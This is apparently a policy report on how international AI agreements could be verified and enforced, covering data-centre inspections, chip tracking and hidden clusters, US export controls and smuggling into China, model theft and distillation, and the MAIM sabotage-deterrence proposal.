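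Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces an average of one false accusation per 1,000 day-long checks of honest data centres. A single data centre would take almost three years to undergo that many checks, but a network of 1,000 would undergo them every day. If another data centre joined that network and cheated using the strongest disguise, it would have an 87 percent chance of setting off an alarm on its first day. The 1,000 honest data centres would set off one on average, so an alarm that day would be slightly more likely to point to an honest data centre than to the cheat.

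Inspectors should therefore treat an alarm from a meter as a reason to look more closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then re-run more samples or interview more staff at that site, and ask for more intrusive access only if doubts remain. An honest host would lose little in the early stages, but if false alarms continued, it might suspect that some were deliberate.

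### What is not ready, and what inspectors could do without it

Most of the technical layers are still designs. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress on a long list of engineering problems. Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the most useful ones for checking a treaty are the furthest from ready. These include reliable meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

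Ansari warns that this may be too slow, because governments can currently influence chip design through a few manufacturers but may not be able to by the time the technology is ready. Producing the equipment would also be a large job, since inspectors might need a sensor for nearly every AI chip to keep the margin of error small. By one estimate, Nvidia alone shipped between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. That year, researchers received $4.1 million in grants for the proposal to put a secure processor beside each chip, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average hour in the third quarter of 2026.

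Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none left the building. With repeated visits, they could reasonably check whether a state was following a rule about how many chips it may own or where it may keep them, without needing any data from the chips themselves.

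Inspectors could also check how the chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. A group could still run a model and send out its text answers, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables, but they would not need to see the host's code. Engineers could probably set this up with small changes to existing equipment.

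Physical inspection is much less useful when the rule concerns the model itself. Walking around a data centre cannot show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the host is using the same model that inspectors tested. To check either, inspectors need access to the model and a secure place to test it. Scher and Thiergart accept that a computing centre trusted by both sides is a lot to ask, and they assume throughout that governments badly want an agreement.

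More visits also let inspectors see more, which worsens the transparency-security trade-off. An early agreement might therefore have to cover only civilian data centres, with simple rules about chips and cables. A state could then move its forbidden work to the military sites the agreement left out.

### AI in military devices

In an Oxford study, Harack and colleagues found that AI in mobile military devices would be much harder to verify than AI in data centres. A drone may carry a single small chip, and it rarely stays in one place. Sensors that measure a large data centre to within a few percent do not help inspectors find a small model running on one chip in the field.

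An inspector could examine a drone's software, but the crew could replace it as soon as the inspector left. Inspectors who opened the drone might also learn how its sensors worked or how to jam its radio, and few armed forces would let a rival do that. They would be just as reluctant to accept a security feature that blocked unapproved software, because they would worry that an enemy could use it to disable their weapons in a war.

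States might do better to check how developers train military models. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit frontier models specialised for military use by restricting their training data, such as data about weapons. Inspectors could look for such data in declared training runs without needing access to any weapons. But Baker and colleagues add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. An army that needs a model only to recognise tanks could train it on far fewer chips than the six layers are designed to monitor.

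## Could a state hide a large AI project?

Inspectors can check a declared data centre because the state has told them where it is. A state that wanted to break an agreement might declare all but one of its data centres. To guard against this, other governments would have to track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre that inspectors can visit. They would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own, which is much harder.

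### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the parts of a frontier AI chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

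*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could use this concentration to track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production by closing the handful of plants that make the chips. A state could not build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

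To track chips, every firm that makes, tests, ships or installs one would record its serial number. If a plant has shipped 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors have found 990,000 in declared data centres and proof that owners scrapped another 6,000, that leaves 4,000 to explain. The records would show who last had them, so inspectors would know whom to ask first.

China is the main complication, because it is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold back Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. Foreign suppliers will then know less about how many AI chips China has. An agreement would need inspectors in Chinese chip plants, and China would presumably want the same access to the plants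 that supply the United States.

Starting to track chips early would also help. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips would double roughly every nine months, according to the newsletter *Weekly*. At that rate, governments would have tracked half of all AI chips from the factory nine months after tracking began, and seven-eighths after 27 months. The number of untracked chips would stop growing once tracking began, but every nine months of delay would double it.

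### Who owns the chips that already exist?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the total to named companies. It assigned another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

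Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could therefore account for most of it by dealing with these five American companies.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers base their count of chip ownership on estimates of total sales. They have not tracked individual chips. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers, all giant cloud companies, bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The researchers divide that half using analysts' estimates and check the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment.

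That method is sensible for studying the industry, but an agreement would need much more precise estimates. A 1 percent error in an estimate of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough for twenty data centres with 10,000 chips each. The estimates also show who owns the chips but not where they are, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips. They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, so the untraced chips could in theory fill a site two-thirds as powerful. The reliability of the limit also depends on the ownership estimates used to calculate it.

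### Where are they?

By September 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centers covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten report an older figure, that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

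The newest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-centre database gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, which is too wide for the last two points of growth to mean much. Still, a small research organisation using mostly public sources has roughly tripled its coverage in a year, and an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

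Most of the compute that Epoch AI has not located is not secret. The database focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI says the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount.

A bigger reason for caution is that Epoch AI has mostly found sites that nobody was trying to hide. Most are in the United States, where companies announce new data centres and apply for permits for buildings and backup generators. Researchers read these, then look for the site in satellite images. They have done this abroad too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 MW of power for its computers. But the estimate relies partly on company disclosures, which a secret military site would not provide.

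### What can satellites find?

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise from above because they produce so much heat that they need rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Researchers look for this equipment, along with backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site is tiny by current standards, given that Colossus 2 draws 1,246 MW.

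The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin and comes from one project, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four that were smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Searches may also miss some data centres above 10 MW, since Epoch AI has found large ones without the cooling equipment it usually looks for.

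Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings, and there are more buildings to check. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. An inspectorate could investigate every site on a list of 1,300, but not every medium-sized commercial building in the world.

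Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but only if the power company hands them over, and other industries use power in the same way.

These limits apply even when nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think other governments could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

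Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of power its computers use. A 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 100 MW site about $3.8 billion. The larger sum would stand out even in a big defence budget, and more officials, builders and engineers would have to know what it was for.

### The people who would have to keep the secret

Any of those people might talk, and three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend on it.

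A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report a violation and protects them afterwards. One report can lead inspectors to a building that satellites would have missed. But reports can be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors still have to check the site. A state can also punish whistleblowers before any foreign body can protect them.

Inspectors interview researchers about what they have been working on, then compare their answers with one another and with the organisation's records. This is practical because few people can do the most advanced work. In a draft agreement published in 2025, Aaron Scher and other MIRI researchers put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.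 If several well-known engineers left their jobs and their government would not say where they had gone, inspectors would have a reason to ask more questions.

Interviews need the host state's consent, but intelligence agencies can work without it by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and questioning defectors. They can also combine a vague rumour with a satellite image and a suspicious purchase, none of which would prove much alone. However, they may be unwilling to show other governments how they got their evidence.

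A simple calculation shows why secrecy gets harder as a project grows. If each of n people has a chance q of exposing the project in any month, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so within m months is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵐ.

Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it each month. Over a year, a project with 50 people has about a 6 percent chance of being exposed, one with 500 has about a 45 percent chance, and one with 5,000 is almost certain to be exposed.

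Real people do not act independently, and nobody knows q. It may be far lower in a state that screens its staff carefully and punishes their families. If q were one in 100,000, the 500-person project would have only a 6 percent chance of exposure in a year. Defectors eventually revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a state might finish an AI project with a short breakout time long before anyone came forward.

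A large AI project could also come to need fewer people. Barnett points out that if AI systems learn to do AI research, restrictions on human researchers will become far less effective. If a project needed only 50 people, inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Which check fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping declared data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing hidden capacity. For each problem, they ask how little compute a violation could need before the available measures stop working, a level they call the enforcement breaking point.

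They then compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways of verifying them, including those of Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. They group the measures into 15 kinds for controlling declared data centres, 11 for controlling new chips and eight for finding hidden sites. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, six include satellites and five include protection for whistleblowers. Two contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

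A longer list of measures isn't necessarily better, but the comparison supports their complaint that proposals concentrate on watching known data centres, even though finding hidden ones is the task they expect to fail first. Inspectors can monitor each known chip and use a register to track each new one, whether it ends up in a group of 100,000 or 100. Smaller limits make this work more expensive but still possible. But a hidden data centre becomes harder to find as it shrinks. Even a secret chip factory would be easier to find than the smallest data centre able to break the same rule.

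The level of the limit therefore matters a lot. Four of the eight proposals specify how large a training run must be for an agreement to ban it. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one, the MIRI draft, at 10²⁴. Here is how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half the maximum speed of the chips in the earlier medical example.

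| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A state would need a site with nearly 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and a site that large would be difficult to hide. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month with 1,000 chips, at a site much smaller than satellites can reliably find. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but it would allow much more capable models.

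The MIRI draft also calls for monitoring chip clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Nobody could find clusters that small from space. Inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and people who reported what they knew.

### Better algorithms make the problem harder

Any limit on compute will soon need to be lowered, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They improve the design of models, choose better training data and waste fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

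If it falls by a factor of r each year, a project that now needs N₀ chips will need only N₁ after

t = ln(N₀/N₁) / ln r years,

assuming the chips and the length of the training run stay the same. At the slow end of Barnett's range, a project would shrink from 100,000 chips to 10,000 in about two years. At the fast end it would take less than seven months. Shrinking again to 1,000 would take as long again. Governments can't say whether satellites would be useful for several years or only for one, because the estimates are so far apart.

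Better chips have a similar effect because they fit the same compute into a smaller building. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which weakens any rule based on the size of a single site.

Lowering the limit would keep it in line with the danger, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Governments could also try to slow the progress itself by restricting research. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, but expects them to be hard to verify. Even a state with no secret research programme would have to show that it had none.

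Tracking would also fail if compute needs fell far enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards people buy for games. Barnett describes an extreme case in which a single gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A register of data-centre chips would not help in that case. The conclusion that tracking would still work under a lower limit therefore holds only while dangerous training needs specialised chips.

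### Would anyone notice, and for how long?

MIRI's argument that governments could catch a large secret project depends on current conditions. A few firms make the chips, most of the world's AI compute is in relatively few large data centres, and few researchers know how to build a frontier model. A state could perhaps get around one of these obstacles, but to hide a large project it would have to get around all of them at once for months.

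Barnett accepts these facts but warns that they may not last. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Some are political, such as the growing influence of AI companies or a war between the United States and China. The ones most relevant to hidden projects are the spread of chips to more owners and countries, better algorithms, and AI systems that automate research. Barnett thinks governments could regain political will, but would find it difficult to take back scattered chips and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress.

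Because models are easy to copy, inspectors would have to find a secret data centre before training ended. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run, so its owner could keep using a copy at a much smaller site.

So far, ownership of chips has become more concentrated, the opposite of what Barnett fears. The share held by the five largest American companies rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. But a secret project depends on the number of chips outside monitored sites, and the total number of chips grew quickly over the same period. As Barnett also notes, the number of chips held by everyone else can rise even as their share falls.

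Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early. A sceptic could answer that this argument would justify acting at almost any time. The strongest part of the case is that some of the steps would be useful even to a government that never wanted to halt AI. Listing existing chips and protecting whistleblowers, for example, would help it enforce the rules it already has, at modest cost.

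Other recommendations have greater drawbacks. Barnett wants new chips to report their location continuously and to stop working if they cannot, but a buyer might fear that a foreign government could use this system to switch off its chips. He also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would keep chips where inspectors could find them, but it would give those companies more power over everyone else.

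Military sites would remain a problem. Barnett expects some states to refuse inspections there, and suggests satellite images, studies of power supplies and records of chip sales as partial substitutes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. For example, the US government might know that 5,000 Chinese chips were missing and that a nearby base was using more electricity than before, but be unable to tell whether the two were connected. The Chinese government could face the same uncertainty about an American base. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are.

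## Can a state be held back without its consent?

Inspections and chip registers need some cooperation from the state they cover. Without that cooperation, a government can still try to deny a rival what it needs to build advanced AI, or threaten to damage any project that goes too far. The United States has tried to deny China these inputs since 2022. The best-known proposal for using threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in 2025.

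### How the American chip controls work

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but the US government can restrict who buys them. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip plant uses American equipment. A chip may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) even if it never enters the United States.

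The first broad controls on AI chips came in October 2022. They covered chips above a certain performance level and the machines for making them, because China could otherwise have imported the machines and made its own. BIS says the aim is to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make ones critical for military advantage.

Since then BIS has repeatedly closed gaps in the rules. It tightened the performance limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which they owned at least a half share. Liu reported in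 *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (2025) that this could affect tens of thousands of companies.

Washington has also loosened the controls. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It lifted the H20 restriction that July, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and that a third party in the United States must test the chips first.

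### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer.

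BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It regulates the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies based in Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future exports.

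"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s together reach the limit. About 330 of Nvidia's newer chips would reach it, according to Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

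At half their maximum speed, 760 H100s would do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is more than three times what DeepSeek-V3 took to train, but only about a fortieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to train smaller models. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between connected sites. A customer could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, though these would be harder to combine for a large training run.

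BIS also now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will send them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list. But Chinese companies may still rent chips abroad for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and may use data centres inside the United States.

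The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates of the same total.

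One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts with reports of chips leaving the legal market. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared, and two cases account for about 90 percent of them. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China.

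The other estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brought the estimate to 700,000.

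The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about sales that nobody has seen. The detection rate, for example, comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have overlapping ranges, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

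Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud providers own and allows for what American developers use. It concludes that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million. The higher figure is more than four times the total AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, as implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

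Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling would supply another 7 percent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports these figures and says the rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government should be able to see what cloud companies sell to Chinese customers, even if it doesn't restrict the sales. Otherwise, officials have little idea how well their controls are working.

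### The chips China makes and the chips it turns away

Few of the H200s that Washington agreed to sell to China arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Congress in July 2026 that the quantity was still very small. The Chinese government was holding the chips back, so the small quantity was not a sign of weak demand. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

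Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Beijing was reluctant to approve more because it didn't want the industry to depend on American technology, and it reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China, but did not explain why.

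Huawei's chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Feith, who supports the controls, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best and could be 17 times more powerful by 2027.

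China could make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. But a processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which SemiAnalysis considers the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that many Chinese chips have defects and that the supply is divided among many developers, which makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster.

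### Stealing a model or copying it

A state that lacks the chips to train a model can also steal one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a small portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's systems, from bribing staff to planting faulty hardware. It sets out five levels of security, the highest designed to withstand the most capable states, and concludes that reaching that level would need far more investment.

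Thieves have already targeted leading AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Those files did not include a finished model. A state that stole one would still need chips to run many copies or train it further, so chip controls would have some effect. The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights, but this makes no difference to theft because a licence requirement was unlikely to stop a thief.

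In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering the same abilities through trial and error. The company that owns the stronger model may have trouble noticing, because each question can look like an ordinary customer's.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with these companies, so it stands to benefit from the accusation. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but said its web data contained text written by other AI systems.

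It is uncertain how much distillation helps. Companies can try to limit it by closing suspicious accounts or hiding a model's detailed reasoning. Distillation can bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one, but it can't easily produce a model better than the original. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead might therefore worry about it less than one that feared any rival having a dangerous ability.

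### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters say the controls preserve a large American lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that, if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. That would let American companies train larger models and run them for more customers. Governments would also have more time to prepare for a dangerous capability if a rival took longer to develop it.

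The main objection is that each new control gives China another reason to replace American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. The day after BIS released the November rule, SMIC shares rose as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China wants to stop depending on the United States within two to three years, and that this timeline "has accelerated".

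The Institute for Progress answers that Beijing will favour Chinese chips whatever Washington does, so American sales would add to China's computing power without slowing Chinese chipmakers. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this, since Beijing would have let them in if it mainly wanted as much compute as possible. But the controls may have caused this reluctance, by giving Beijing good reason not to depend on a supplier that has cut off sales before.

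It is also unclear how much the controls have delayed China. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, despite the much larger gap in computing power. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

China's government objects to the controls on principle. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the US applies its own law to trade between other countries. He also accused the US of stretching the idea of national security and breaking an understanding between the two governments. The US government says the rule only closes a way around existing restrictions.

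China has used similar methods. In October 2025 it claimed the right to license some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). The controls copied the 50 percent ownership test in the American rule on subsidiaries, and Chinese officials presented them partly as a response to that rule.

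Minerals give China considerable power to retaliate. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that Chinese export controls helped force Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. A policy of denial can therefore harm the country that adopts it.

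### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state building superintelligence might use it to dominate other countries or might lose control of it. Either danger would give rivals a strong reason to stop the project, and the paper considers AI projects relatively easy to disrupt. Each state therefore expects sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, which should discourage it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading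 AI powers.

The attacker would first use spies to find out what its rival was building. An insider, perhaps under blackmail, might then tamper with the model's weights or training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the attacker could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling. It could then bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

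Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this to be stable without some effort. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put large data centres far from cities, to reduce deaths if one were attacked. States would also need to be open enough about their AI work for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, and skilled enough at cyberattacks to have options short of bombing.

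MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait because it can still destroy its attacker after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. A state that waits too long may find its rival too powerful to stop, but one that acts too early may attack a project that posed no danger.

### The objections to MAIM

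One difficulty is seeing the danger in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a state watching chips and data centres might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or see one where there was none. Spies could fill some of the gaps, but more aggressive spying could increase tension. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect intelligence agencies to learn a great deal from the staff and poorly protected computers of leading AI companies. That is plausible today, but it would become less so if companies improved their security against theft. Measures that protect a model's weights would also make it harder for a rival to see that a project was harmless.

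The line a state must not cross is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human help and quickly produce better systems. But companies will probably automate research gradually, so two governments could disagree about whether a laboratory had started such a recursion. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis (2025) argues that deterrence needs a clear line that comes early enough for others to respond. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to define, but it would forbid much ordinary work and would need lowering as algorithms improved.

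In their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) doubt that the attacks would achieve enough. Sabotage might only delay a project. If each cyberattack set a developer back two months and took four months to prepare, the project would still make two months of progress every four months, and so would finish in twice the time. Developers also keep copies of their models, so destroying a data centre need not destroy the work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that protecting data centres, for example by burying them, would take a state years, and that its rivals could attack before it had finished.

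An attack can also make the target more determined. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq to keep Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear weapon. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack led Iraq to start the secret weapons programme that later escaped the IAEA's inspectors. One case can't show that sabotage usually backfires, but it shows why counting the months of delay is not enough to judge whether an attack worked.

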